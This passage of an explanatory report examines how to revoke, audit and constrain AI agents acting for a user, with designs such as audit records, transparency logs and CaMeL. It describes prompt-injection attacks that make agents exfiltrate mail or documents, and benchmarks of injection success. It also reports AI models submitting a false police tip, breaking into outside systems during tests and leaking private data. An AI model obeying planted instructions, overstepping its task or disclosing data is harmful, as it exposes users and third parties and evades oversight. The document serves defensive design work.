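No employer manages Ruth's calendar or airline account. Model Context Protocol describes individual consent as ideal for consumers because it gives them control over who can access their data. Ruth has that control when she grants access, but to end that access, she has to remember each service and find its settings.

**A consumer identity provider.** Nothing in ID-JAG restricts it to employers, so it could also work with the Google and Apple accounts that many people use to sign in to other companies' sites. Parecki and colleagues describe an email program that uses a person's sign-in to access another company's calendar without sending the person through the browser again. If Ruth signed in to her calendar and the airline with the same account, that account's provider could approve or cut off her agent's connections to both. The calendar and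 the airline would have to accept the provider's grants, and Ruth would need a settings page in place of an administrator. This is technically the shortest route, but it would give more power to companies that often sell agents themselves. It also leaves out every account that she signs in to with a separate password.

**User-Managed Access.** The Kantara Initiative, an identity standards group, published version 2.0 of this OAuth extension in 2018. It lets a person choose one authorization server for accounts at many services:

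1. Ruth connects her calendar and airline accounts to the server she has chosen.
2. Her agent asks the calendar for access. The calendar gets a "permission ticket" from Ruth's server and hands it to the agent.
3. The agent takes the ticket to Ruth's server, with any evidence the server demands about who is asking.
4. The server applies the rules Ruth has set, or asks her, and issues a token that the calendar accepts.

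Ruth could then see and withdraw permissions in one place, and the rules could differ between agents. Of the existing standards, this comes closest to what she needs. But every service has to let an outside server decide who gets into its accounts. An airline gains little from that and takes on the risk that the server makes a mistake. Britain's pensions dashboards, which let people find all their pensions at once, are built on User-Managed Access, but the law requires pension schemes to connect.

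**Account permission pages** such as Google's need no agreement between companies. Each covers only one company's accounts, so Ruth would have to keep her own list of the pages, which is tedious but works today.

**Phone and desktop operating systems.** An operating system can stop a program regardless of which services it uses. Phones already let people withdraw an app's access to contacts, photos or location from one settings menu. In late 2025 Microsoft began testing a feature that runs agents in Windows accounts separate from the user's, with access to selected folders. This would suit an agent that runs on Ruth's laptop. But if the agent runs on its provider's servers, deleting the app from the device doesn't disable the tokens and browser cookies stored in the cloud.

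**An agent with a duty of loyalty.** The law could require the agent provider to manage Ruth's connections in her interest. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that companies trusted with people's data shouldn't use it, or design their products, in ways that conflict with those people's interests. A loyal provider would have to tell Ruth what its agent can reach and close the connections when she asks, even if it would profit from keeping them. It also couldn't steer her to an airline that pays it a commission. The provider is well placed to manage the connections because it knows which ones its agent uses. But a legal duty on the provider doesn't stop an attacker who has taken control of the agent, so Ruth still needs a way to cut the agent off without its cooperation.

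For now, an individual's best option is to use permission pages together with an agent provider that offers a "disconnect everything" button. The button should revoke the tokens at each service, because deleting only the provider's copies would leave any stolen copies working.

### The danger of a single controller

A party that can open all of Ruth's accounts to an agent is a valuable target for attackers. In 2023, attackers broke into the customer-support system of Okta, which other companies rely on to control sign-in. Okta reported that the attackers obtained files belonging to 134 customers and used session tokens from those files to hijack the Okta sessions of five of them.

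The controller can also fail. If agents need a new grant every five minutes, an outage at the identity provider halts all of them within minutes, perhaps halfway through changing a flight. Longer-lived tokens or a fallback to individual sign-in would keep the agents running, but both weaken the cut-off. An employer could reasonably accept outages for agents that make payments and allow longer-lived tokens for those that only look up documents.

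Abuse by the company that runs a controller is harder to detect than a failure. The company can see which services Ruth uses and when, even if it never reads her mail. If it also sells an agent, it could make rival agents harder to connect and call this a security measure. An employer can negotiate a contract or move to another identity provider, at considerable expense. But Ruth would have little leverage if the company behind her sign-in suspended her, and she could lose access to her accounts.

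These risks come mostly from the power to grant access, which a controller for private individuals may not need. Ruth could approve each connection at the service, as she does now, and the service could report it to a separate company that keeps her list. That company could send only "pause" and "revoke" messages. Anyone who took it over could interrupt her trip and learn which airline she uses, but couldn't read her email or buy a ticket. If the company failed or refused to act, Ruth could still cut off access at each service herself. The Shared Signals Framework could carry the messages if the calendar and the airline agreed to accept them from a company Ruth chose.

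## How can agents be monitored without exposing the people they act for?

A pause button is useful only if Ruth knows when to press it. If her agent mistakenly forwards a contract or buys the wrong ticket, somebody has to notice it in a record of what the agent did. But a record detailed enough to explain the mistake also shows where Ruth is going, whom she is meeting and how much she is willing to pay.

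### What a record has to contain

A useful record shows who wanted the action, which agent took it, what permission the agent had, what it did and to what, and how that turned out. If the airline supported a common interface, its record of Ruth's ticket might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "airline-90417",
  "trace_id": "trip-7c2e",
  "parent_id": "approval-002",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T16:42:10Z",
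  "recorded_by": "airline-booking-service",
  "on_behalf_of": "ruth",
  "actor": {
    "provider": "agent-provider",
    "product": "travel-agent-product",
    "instance": "trip-agent-4821"
  },
  "permission": {
    "type": "flight_purchase",
    "max_total": "600.00 USD",
    "expires_at": "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z"
  },
  "action": "book",
  "resource": "Denver, out 2026-12-08, back 2026-12-09",
  "result": { "status": "ticketed", "charged": "540.00 USD" }
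}
```

The "trace_id" is the trip's shared reference number. The "parent_id" identifies the event that led to this one, which here is Ruth's approval of the purchase terms. The airline can copy the user and the agent from a token that names both. The airline repeats the price limit because an investigator who saw only a $540 charge couldn't tell whether Ruth had allowed it.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an IETF draft (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), gives a sample record with a similar layout. The record shows that an agent called a calendar service to create an event, but not which event or whether the call succeeded. The draft describes the field names as placeholders, so these details are easy to add. A log should also include refusals. If the trip agent requests payroll files from the mail service three times and is refused each time, nothing has leaked,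 but Ruth's employer has a good reason to investigate.

The draft proposes four types of record. On Ruth's trip they would cover:

- **Interactions**, such as her original instruction and any approvals she gives.
- **Actions**, such as the purchase above.
- **Delegations**, such as the trip agent handing the mailbox search to another agent, with the scope and end date it passed on.
- **Changes in permission**, such as Ruth raising the limit from $600 to $740.

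An investigator can replay the changes to find out what the agent was allowed to do at 16:42. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the service to record each request as it arrived, rather than as the agent reported it. A hijacked agent could report a flight search while mailing contracts to a stranger.

### Why separate logs don't fit together

Without a shared identifier, the logs of the same trip might contain these entries:

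| Log | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's identity provider | 16:01:12 | "ruth" signed in to the travel agent |
| Mail service | 16:05:40 | Token 5512 opened message 3391 |
| Agent provider | 16:42:08 | Run 88 of trip-agent-4821 clicked "Buy" |
| Airline | 16:42:10 | Customer 20417733 bought a ticket |

The entries have only the approximate time in common, and computers' clocks differ. If the airline sells 200 tickets a minute and its clock could be two seconds ahead of or behind the agent provider's, about 13 purchases would match the click. An investigator could narrow these down by destination and price, but a calendar lookup has far fewer such details.

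The agent can create a random identifier when the task starts and send it with every request, so that each service can copy it into its log. Web developers already do this with the Trace Context standard. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose extending it to identify the user, the chain of agents and the current permission.

The chain breaks at any service that ignores the identifier. Replying to their proposal, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on steps that use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. Ruth's purchase in a signed-in browser is such a step. It looks like an ordinary customer's purchase, so the airline has no reason to expect an identifier.

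### What developers already record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records developers use to find faults in software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and using a tool. Each operation produces a "span", a timed entry that can contain other spans. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.39 of the conventions added MCP. The monitoring company Honeycomb requires a conversation identifier so it can gather everything an agent did in one session.

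Ruth's agent provider could use this format to find out why the agent chose a fare. The mail service and the airline could use it too, which makes it a sensible starting point for a common record. However, the conventions were still marked as under development this spring, and they change often. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the company that supplies the model, but OpenTelemetry told developers of existing software not to switch to newer conventions by default, so two logs can hold the same fact under different names.

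The bigger gap is the lack of information about permission. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the spec's agent fields give an agent's identifier, name and version, which a developer needs to trace a fault to a particular build. The fields don't show who authorized the agent, within what limits, or whether it stayed within them, which an auditor needs to know.

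### The AUDIT proposal

This difference between logging and auditing was on the agenda of Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), a "birds of a feather" session at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether enough people want a new working group. Kühlewind (2026) had first requested a session in May, but the IETF declined that request in July.

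In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture for the proposal, ordinary logs record isolated events, such as "payment executed". Auditing connects each event to what the user asked for, who passed authority to whom, and what permission applied at the time. The audit records also have to convince someone who doesn't trust the agent, so an independent service should keep them.

For example, a user asks their agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

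Auditing in this sense happens after the agent has acted. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave using the records to stop an agent mid-task out of scope, so Ruth's airline would still need to enforce her price limit itself.

The IETF scheduled 30 minutes to discuss the proposed group's scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. It isn't yet clear whether the IETF will form the group. The architecture is still an individual draft, and most of the detailed formats it calls for don't exist yet.

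### Records that nobody can quietly change

Suppose the agent paid $740 for a ticket and the airline, which should have refused the purchase, later changed its record to $540. A transparency log would expose the change. The IETF's design for one, known as SCITT, came out of work on supply chains, where a buyer may want proof of what a supplier stated about a product. Applied to Ruth's ticket, it would work roughly like this:

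1. The airline calculates a fingerprint of the record, a short string that would change completely if anyone altered a single character. It signs the fingerprint and sends it to a separate company that runs the log.
2. The log operator adds the fingerprint to a list that can only grow, and returns a receipt.
3. If Ruth disputes the charge, her bank calculates the fingerprint again from the airline's record and checks it against the receipt.

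The receipt can be short even if the log is huge, because the operator usually combines fingerprints in pairs. With four records, whose fingerprints are *h₁* to *h₄*, and a fingerprint function *H*, it calculates:

*root* = *H*(*H*(*h₁*, *h₂*), *H*(*h₃*, *h₄*))

The operator signs the root. To show that the third record is in the log, the receipt only has to include *h₄* and *H*(*h₁*, *h₂*). The bank already has *h₃* and can calculate the root from these. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the receipt, so about 20 are enough for a million records.

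Kühlewind and Birkholz want to allow log entries that contain only a fingerprint of the record, with the record itself stored elsewhere. The airline should add a random number to the record before it calculates the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone who suspected that Ruth had flown to Denver could calculate fingerprints for all the likely tickets and look for a match. Even with the random number, the log still shows when something happened.

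A transparency log can't correct a record that was false when the airline registered it, and it doesn't help if the airline never writes one. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with companies that all collude. Registering records makes sense for purchases and other serious actions, but registering every message an agent opens would add work and leak timing information for little benefit.

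### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form saying that it might have information about a case. The site's records list the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

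The police knew nothing about the incident until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. Authorities called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behavior, and describes the impact of the cases it found as minimal.

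Both sides had records. The police found the tip once they knew to look for it, and Anthropic must have kept some trace of the run to discover it at all. Other records would have been more useful:

| Record | Who could keep it | Would it have exposed the tip sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the tip | Police website | No, because it looked like any other spam |
| Full transcript of the run | Anthropic | Only if someone had read it |
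| A separate entry for every form submitted, with the site's address and purpose | Anthropic | Yes, possibly the same day, with an alert for sensitive forms |
| The agent provider's name and a run number, attached to the request | Both | Yes, if the site checked for them and reported the tip to Anthropic |
| The permission in force | Anthropic | Probably not, because the task itself was so broad |

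The alert would need to cover more than .gov addresses, because the police site's address ends in .com.

Searching transcripts afterwards is much harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for more serious cases, in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it thought Claude could have had internet access. The scan was incomplete, and in August Anthropic found another incident, from January, after assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

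Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. A person spending 30 seconds on each flagged transcript would need about 38 years of full-time work. If each run had a field that reliably recorded whether it reached the internet, a simple lookup could have replaced the initial scan.

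The transcripts that Anthropic lists came from testing and training. If an agent provider ran the same search on transcripts from its customers' agents, a model would read those customers' emails and travel plans. A record of each form submission would let the provider look for sensitive actions without reading most of that material.

### Pooled monitoring

Companies can detect some problems only by sharing information. Suppose an attacker plants the same instruction on hundreds of websites, and it affects agents from five providers. Each provider sees a handful of odd requests, which it might dismiss as ordinary errors. If the five compared these requests, they would see the pattern.

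Companies could pool their logs in one place. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest an optional query interface that would let auditors look up records by session, user, agent, tool or period, subject to privacy controls. If enough companies took part, an investigator could find every agent that had visited an infected page, but an employee of the pool could also look up everything a particular user's agents had done.

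Sharing warnings exposes much less. A provider that discovers the planted instruction can send other providers the instruction's text and the addresses of the pages containing it, without saying whose agent read it. Security companies have long exchanged the addresses of malicious sites this way. A service could also report a misbehaving agent to its provider, using the identifier that only the two of them share.

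If companies share warnings instead of logs, they can share only what somebody has already noticed. Philadelphia's spam filter caught the false tip, but nobody recognized it as an agent's work, so there was no warning to send. If a hundred police departments had each received such a tip without recognizing its source, there would still have been no warnings, though shared logs might have revealed the pattern. A reasonable compromise would be to share regular counts, such as how many forms each provider's agents submitted to police sites that week. Small counts can still identify people, so companies should omit or combine the smallest ones.

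Companies would also have to check warnings before acting on them, because a competitor could falsely report an agent to get services to block it.

### What the records reveal about Ruth

In a post about the November meeting, Flanagan argues that an agent's records can be more revealing than a browsing history. A browsing history might show that somebody visited several airline websites, while an agent's records might show that they asked for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The request includes the person's aim and limits, which someone who saw only the web visits would have to guess.

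The airline could use even the modest record of Ruth's ticket against her. To enforce her limit, the airline has to know that she will pay up to $600, which gives it a reason to show her agent fares of $590. If it keeps these records, it could build a history of her limits and learn what she pays when a trip is urgent.

Flanagan is particularly concerned about identifiers that let services link a person's activities. The shared identifier for Ruth's trip does this by design. If "trip-agent-4821" also stays the same for a year, the airline and the calendar service could link all her trips and anything else she uses the agent for.

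Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that an identifier passed between companies can reveal the size and shape of a task and who took part in it, and that people already use similar data to profile accounts and scout targets. They offer several partial remedies, and other methods come from work on digital credentials, but all of them make some kind of investigation harder.

### Different identifiers for each service

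The agent provider could keep a secret key *K* and use HMAC, the keyed calculation behind macaroons, to give each service its own version of an identifier:

- Airline: HMAC(*K*, "trip-agent-4821, airline")
- Calendar: HMAC(*K*, "trip-agent-4821, calendar")

The airline sees the same value every time, so it can still recognize or block Ruth's agent. The calendar company sees a different value, and neither company can work out that the two are linked. The provider would do the same with the identifier for the trip.

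But the airline and the calendar also know Ruth's name or email address, and can link her activity that way. Separate identifiers protect her best on sites that don't need to know who she is, such as a fare comparison site.

They also make an investigation depend on whoever holds *K*. If the agent provider is at fault, it could refuse to link the records or claim to have lost the key. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the shared identifier to a particular auditor instead. Each service would store an encrypted version that it can't read, and the auditor could later decrypt these and link the records. Ruth and the services would have to agree on an auditor beforehand, and a break-in at the auditor could expose the links for everyone who uses it.

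### Showing only part of a record

With selective disclosure, the airline adds a random number to each field of a record, fingerprints each field separately, and signs the list of fingerprints. It gives Ruth the fields and the random numbers. In a dispute over the price, she shows her bank only the limit and the amount charged. The bank can confirm that both come from the record the airline signed without learning where she was going.

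The person who chooses which records to show can also mislead. If Ruth had raised her limit to $800 one hour before the purchase, she could leave out the record of that change. The bank would have to insist on seeing every change in permission for the purchase and check that none were missing. Numbering the changes in sequence would help, since a missing record would leave an obvious gap.

### Anonymous credentials

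If a site needs only proof that an accountable person is behind an agent, an anonymous credential can provide it without revealing the person's name. An organization that has checked Ruth's identity issues the credential, and her agent can then prove that it holds a valid one without revealing which one. In the strongest designs, a site can't tell that two visits came from the same agent.

Anonymous credentials don't work for plane tickets. For a police tip line, the choice is harder. Anonymity protects genuine witnesses, but a site that can't recognize an agent can't block it after a false tip or tell its provider which run went wrong. The credential could reveal the provider but not the user. That would have been enough to alert Anthropic. It could also limit each holder to a few tips a day. Some designs let a trusted party identify the holder after serious abuse.

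### Deleting records sooner

Deleting records quickly limits what a thief, an employer or an airline can find in them, but it also destroys evidence of anything discovered late. If Anthropic and the police website had both deleted their records after 30 days, the evidence of the false tip would have disappeared in mid-August, about seven weeks before Anthropic told the police. A 90-day limit would have left nine days to investigate.

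People outside the transaction may need the evidence even later. *EP Architecture* (2026), another IETF draft, describes a case in which an agent's action affects a third party and, months later, an insurer or regulator has to establish who approved what. Companies could handle this by keeping different parts of the evidence for different periods. For example, they could delete the text of Ruth's emails after a few days and the record of which messages the agent opened after six months. The airline will usually have to keep payment records longer anyway.

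### Logs that the user controls

Each service could also send its records to a store Ruth chooses, either on her own computer or with a company she pays. She could then see the whole trip in one place without giving anyone else the same view. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a related option where each agent runs its own store and exchanges records with the agents it deals with. They caution that this requires more trust in the company that runs both the agent and the store.

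A store under Ruth's control works well when she is the victim but badly when she is the suspect. If she had used an agent to send the police false tips, she could delete the log. Signatures from the services would stop her from altering a record, but not from withholding it. Her employer therefore needs its own copy of the records for the work mailbox, and the airline needs its own record of the sale.

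For ordinary consumer use, the best arrangement is probably for each service to keep a short record of its own part under its own identifier for the agent, and to send Ruth a signed copy that includes the identifier for the whole trip. She could then join the records herself or let her bank or an investigator do it. Services would register only purchases and similarly serious actions in a transparency log. Investigators would take longer to reconstruct a case in which the user was the culprit, because they would have to get the records from each service and then the links between them from the agent provider. That delay seems acceptable, since the arrangement avoids giving every airline and calendar company a way to follow what Ruth's agents do elsewhere.

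## What protects the data after an agent has read it?

Access control determines whether Ruth's agent may open the client's email. Once the agent has the text, the mail service can't control where it goes next. Suppose the thread mentions that the client plans to close an office. The agent might needlessly include this in the "special requests" box on the airline's site. Or an instruction planted in the thread might get the agent to send the whole thread to a stranger. In both cases the agent has valid access to the mailbox and the web, so neither service's access checks would stop it.

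Researchers often analyze such cases using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. As *PrivacyFlow* (2026) summarizes it, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender shares it. News of the office closing is appropriate in an email from the client to Ruth but not in an airline's form.

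### Leaks without an attacker

Agents disclose a lot of data by mistake. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and exposed working passwords.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, gave 12 agents 936 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Expedia and eight other applications. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate to go to the hiring manager, and the agent includes a sensitive background check it found along the way. The researchers counted a leak whenever at least one protected detail reached someone who shouldn't have it. These are six of the 12 results:

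| Model and agent software | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

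These rates are much higher than you should expect in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something, and worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that readers could understand on its own. The comparisons are more informative than the rates themselves. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so the software around a model affects how often it leaks data.

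The agents were also better at protecting obviously sensitive data. On average they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details but 76.5% of the booking details.

*CI-Work* (2026), an earlier test of workplace agents, found privacy violations in 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) to 50.9% (Grok-3) of cases. Both of those models are now old. In the same test, models that passed on more of the information a task required also tended to leak more. This trade-off isn't inevitable: in the newer test, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked least and still completed 97% of its tasks.

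### How often planted instructions work

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: reading private data, reading text that an attacker could have written, and communicating with the outside world. Ruth's agent has all three. Removing any one would block the theft, but the agent needs her mail to find the meeting and the web to buy the ticket.

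Workplace products have the same problem. In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the security company PromptArmor showed that planted text could make Atlassian's Rovo agent send out a company's support tickets and internal documents. The attack worked without any employee clicking on anything, and it got around the company's restrictions on web search.

Models have become better at ignoring planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have since been replaced. Some attack strategies worked on several model families.

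More recent results come mostly from the developers:

- **GPT-5.6 Sol.** In August 2026, 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in OpenAI's tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.
- **GPT-6 Sol.** Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives October figures from OpenAI that imply a success rate of about 2.9%.
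- **Claude Opus 5.** The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time when they had 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of such attacks.

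These tests differ too much to rank the models. They also don't measure Ruth's chance of losing data, which depends on how often attackers target her and what her agent can reach. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with a 2.9% success rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who finds wording that works can send it to thousands of people.

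Scores on fixed tests go out of date as attackers learn, so Gray Swan repeats its contest, which it built with government institutes and model developers. It ran the contest several times in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has also started a bounty for attacks on agents in the form companies deploy.

### Labels that travel with the data

In information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, software attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from it, and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, applies this to agents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main parts.

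A planning model sees Ruth's instruction but never her emails. A separate reading model sees the emails but can't use any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. For Ruth's trip, the plan might be:

```python
thread = search_mail("Denver meeting")
trip = read(thread, ["city", "date", "start_time"])
flights = search_flights(trip.city, trip.date)
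choice = pick(flights, arrive_before=trip.start_time, max_price=600)
ask_ruth(choice)
book(choice)
```

Suppose the client's thread contains a planted line telling the agent to forward Ruth's contracts. The labels would work like this:

1. The planning model writes the plan before the agent opens any email, so the planted line can't add a step to it.
2. The interpreter fetches the thread. It records that an outsider wrote it, and that only Ruth, her employer and the client may read it.
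3. The reading model extracts the city, date and start time. The planted line may fool it, but it has no way to send anything. The interpreter accepts only a city, a date and a time from it.
4. The interpreter copies the thread's label to all three values. At this point the airline isn't allowed to receive any of them.
5. The plan calls the flight search. Ruth's employer has a rule that a city and a date from work email may go to approved travel sites, so the interpreter sends those two values. The start time stays with the agent, which uses it to rule out late arrivals.
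6. Before the agent books, the interpreter shows Ruth the flight and points out that the date came from an outsider's email. If the planted line changed the date, she can catch the error here.

If a badly written plan would paste the whole thread into the "special requests" box, the interpreter would block it, so the same check protects against mistakes as well as attacks. A label on Ruth's price limit could also keep it from sites that only show fares.

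Without the rule in step 5, the labels would block the trip altogether. But the rule is also a weak point, because whoever writes it has to anticipate cases where the city and date alone might be confidential, such as when the client is secretly negotiating a merger.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a related problem called label explosion. A language model mixes everything it reads, so its output may depend on any of it. If every output inherits the labels of everything the model has read, the labels soon stop distinguishing one output from another. One suggestion is to estimate how much information an output contains about each source. Another is to ask the user in difficult cases, which adds to the prompts that people already approve without reading.

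Later designs change parts of CaMeL. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the part that reads untrusted text use tools, but restricts its tool use once it has read any such text. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it starts, by tracing the possible paths through it. A rule could require that every path asks Ruth before it books. If a path breaks the rule, the checker shows the planning model which one, so the model can repair the plan. This could prevent an agent from canceling Ruth's old ticket and only then discovering that it isn't allowed to buy a new one. The check treats loops conservatively, so it can also reject safe plans.

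### Passing work between agents, and the cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three agents were asked to summarize job applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. Each agent used CaMeL, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as an instruction from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

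The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source has some task in which text from that source can alter an agent's plan.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output. They tested it on 949 attacks per model, and measured the cost on a separate set of 112 ordinary tasks:

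| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Change in tasks completed, average of five models | – | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
| Change in tasks completed, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | – | −13.4 points | About −14 points |

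Most of the apparent benefit comes from the older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but mainly because of which attacks were tested. According to *Language-Based Agent Control*, OpenAI's automated attacker consistently got past GPT-5.5's defenses. The argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off all rules about where data may go. Their results of zero show that attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but those results aren't evidence that labels prevent leaks within a permitted plan.

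A loss of 14 points means about one more task in seven fails. Ruth might accept that for an agent that handles contracts, but probably not for one that looks up restaurants. The loss was smaller for stronger models, and part of what remains arises because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. The researchers had to add a full description of what each tool returns. Services could publish these descriptions themselves, which would also help agents that don't use CaMeL.

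### Returning less data

A service can also protect data by sending an agent only what its task requires. Ruth's agent needs a city, a date and a time, but the mail service returns the whole thread. If the client sent a calendar invitation, the service could return only its place and time fields. Guo and colleagues placed each protected detail in a document that the agent would naturally open for its task, so returning only the relevant parts of those documents could have prevented many of the leaks they counted.

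If the details are only in ordinary text, the mail service could run its own model to extract them. A line planted in the text might still make that model return the wrong date, but the agent would never receive the contract. The disadvantage is that the agent may need to ask again, for example when it discovers that the client's travel rules are in an attachment.

*PrivacyFlow* describes a test called AgentDAM that gives web agents private data in their instructions and counts any use of it as a leak, whoever receives it. This rule is too strict for Ruth, because her airline needs her name. A service can't decide which data is unnecessary without knowing the task, and telling it the task also reveals information.

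### Memory and retention

Many agents save details for later tasks. If Ruth's agent remembers the client's news, it could mention that news weeks later while planning her family's holiday. Guo and colleagues list requests for reusable templates among the instructions that tended to cause leaks. Such requests can lead an agent to keep sensitive details from one case and use them in others.

A planted instruction can also stay in an agent's memory after Ruth deletes the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to track data in agents, treats changes to memory, like tool calls, as sensitive actions that untrusted text shouldn't influence. The interpreter should therefore check what an agent saves as carefully as what it sends. Saved items should keep their labels and expire with the task unless Ruth decides otherwise, and the agent's memories about her work should be separate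 from those about her family.

Deleting the agent's memory doesn't remove copies elsewhere. Every email that a model reads passes through the company that runs the model, and sometimes through a reseller. To test what happens to such text, the security researcher HD Moore sent AI services about two million prompts from July to November 2026, each with a unique fake secret. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attackers had breached three providers without the providers knowing, resellers had logged prompts, and some services had ignored privacy settings.

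CaMeL doesn't prevent this, because its reading model has to see the email. A common interface could attach a deletion date to the data and require each company to confirm that it deleted the data on time. The confirmation wouldn't prove the deletion, but outsiders could plant fake secrets, as Moore did, to catch some companies that keep the data.

### What companies would have to agree on

The Model Context Protocol already lets a server label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or connected to the outside world. These labels are only hints, as a March post stresses (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server could label a tool read-only and have it delete files, so an agent must not rely on labels from servers it doesn't trust.

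These hints describe the tool rather than the data it returns. A draft by engineers at GitHub and OpenAI would add labels for trust and sensitivity. The sensitivity level could rise as an agent works but never fall, so the software around the model could block messages to outside recipients after the agent reads something private. In March, the draft was one of five competing or overlapping proposals.

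For Ruth's trip, a label that works between companies might look like this:

```json
{
  "value": "2026-12-08",
  "type": "date",
  "derived_from": "mail-service/message-3391",
  "written_by": "outside-sender",
  "may_send_to": ["ruth", "employer", "approved-travel-sites"],
  "delete_after": "2026-12-10",
  "labeled_by": "agent-provider"
}
```

The companies would have to agree on what each field means and how to combine labels when an agent merges two pieces of data. The usual safe rule is that the result may go only to recipients allowed to receive both pieces. The companies also need a way to verify the destination, since a rule about approved travel sites doesn't protect the data if an impostor can pass for one. Data without a label should count as both private and untrusted.

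Signatures are only a partial solution, because the mail service can sign the original message but never sees the date that the agent extracts. It has to trust the agent provider to copy the label correctly. The provider should also remove most of the label before sending the date to the airline, because the label reveals that Ruth's trip is connected to a client's email. Once the airline has the data, no label can force it to delete the data by the requested date.

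### Does any of this help if the model can be misled?

An interface is largely pointless if a single model reads the agent's mail, remembers it and controls a browser, because that model can be taken over by a planted sentence. The agent could then give away the contracts while every token and signature remained valid.

The objection is much weaker if software outside the model decides where data may go. In the labeled flow above, the planted line could completely fool the reading model and still not get the contracts out. But several attacks would remain possible:

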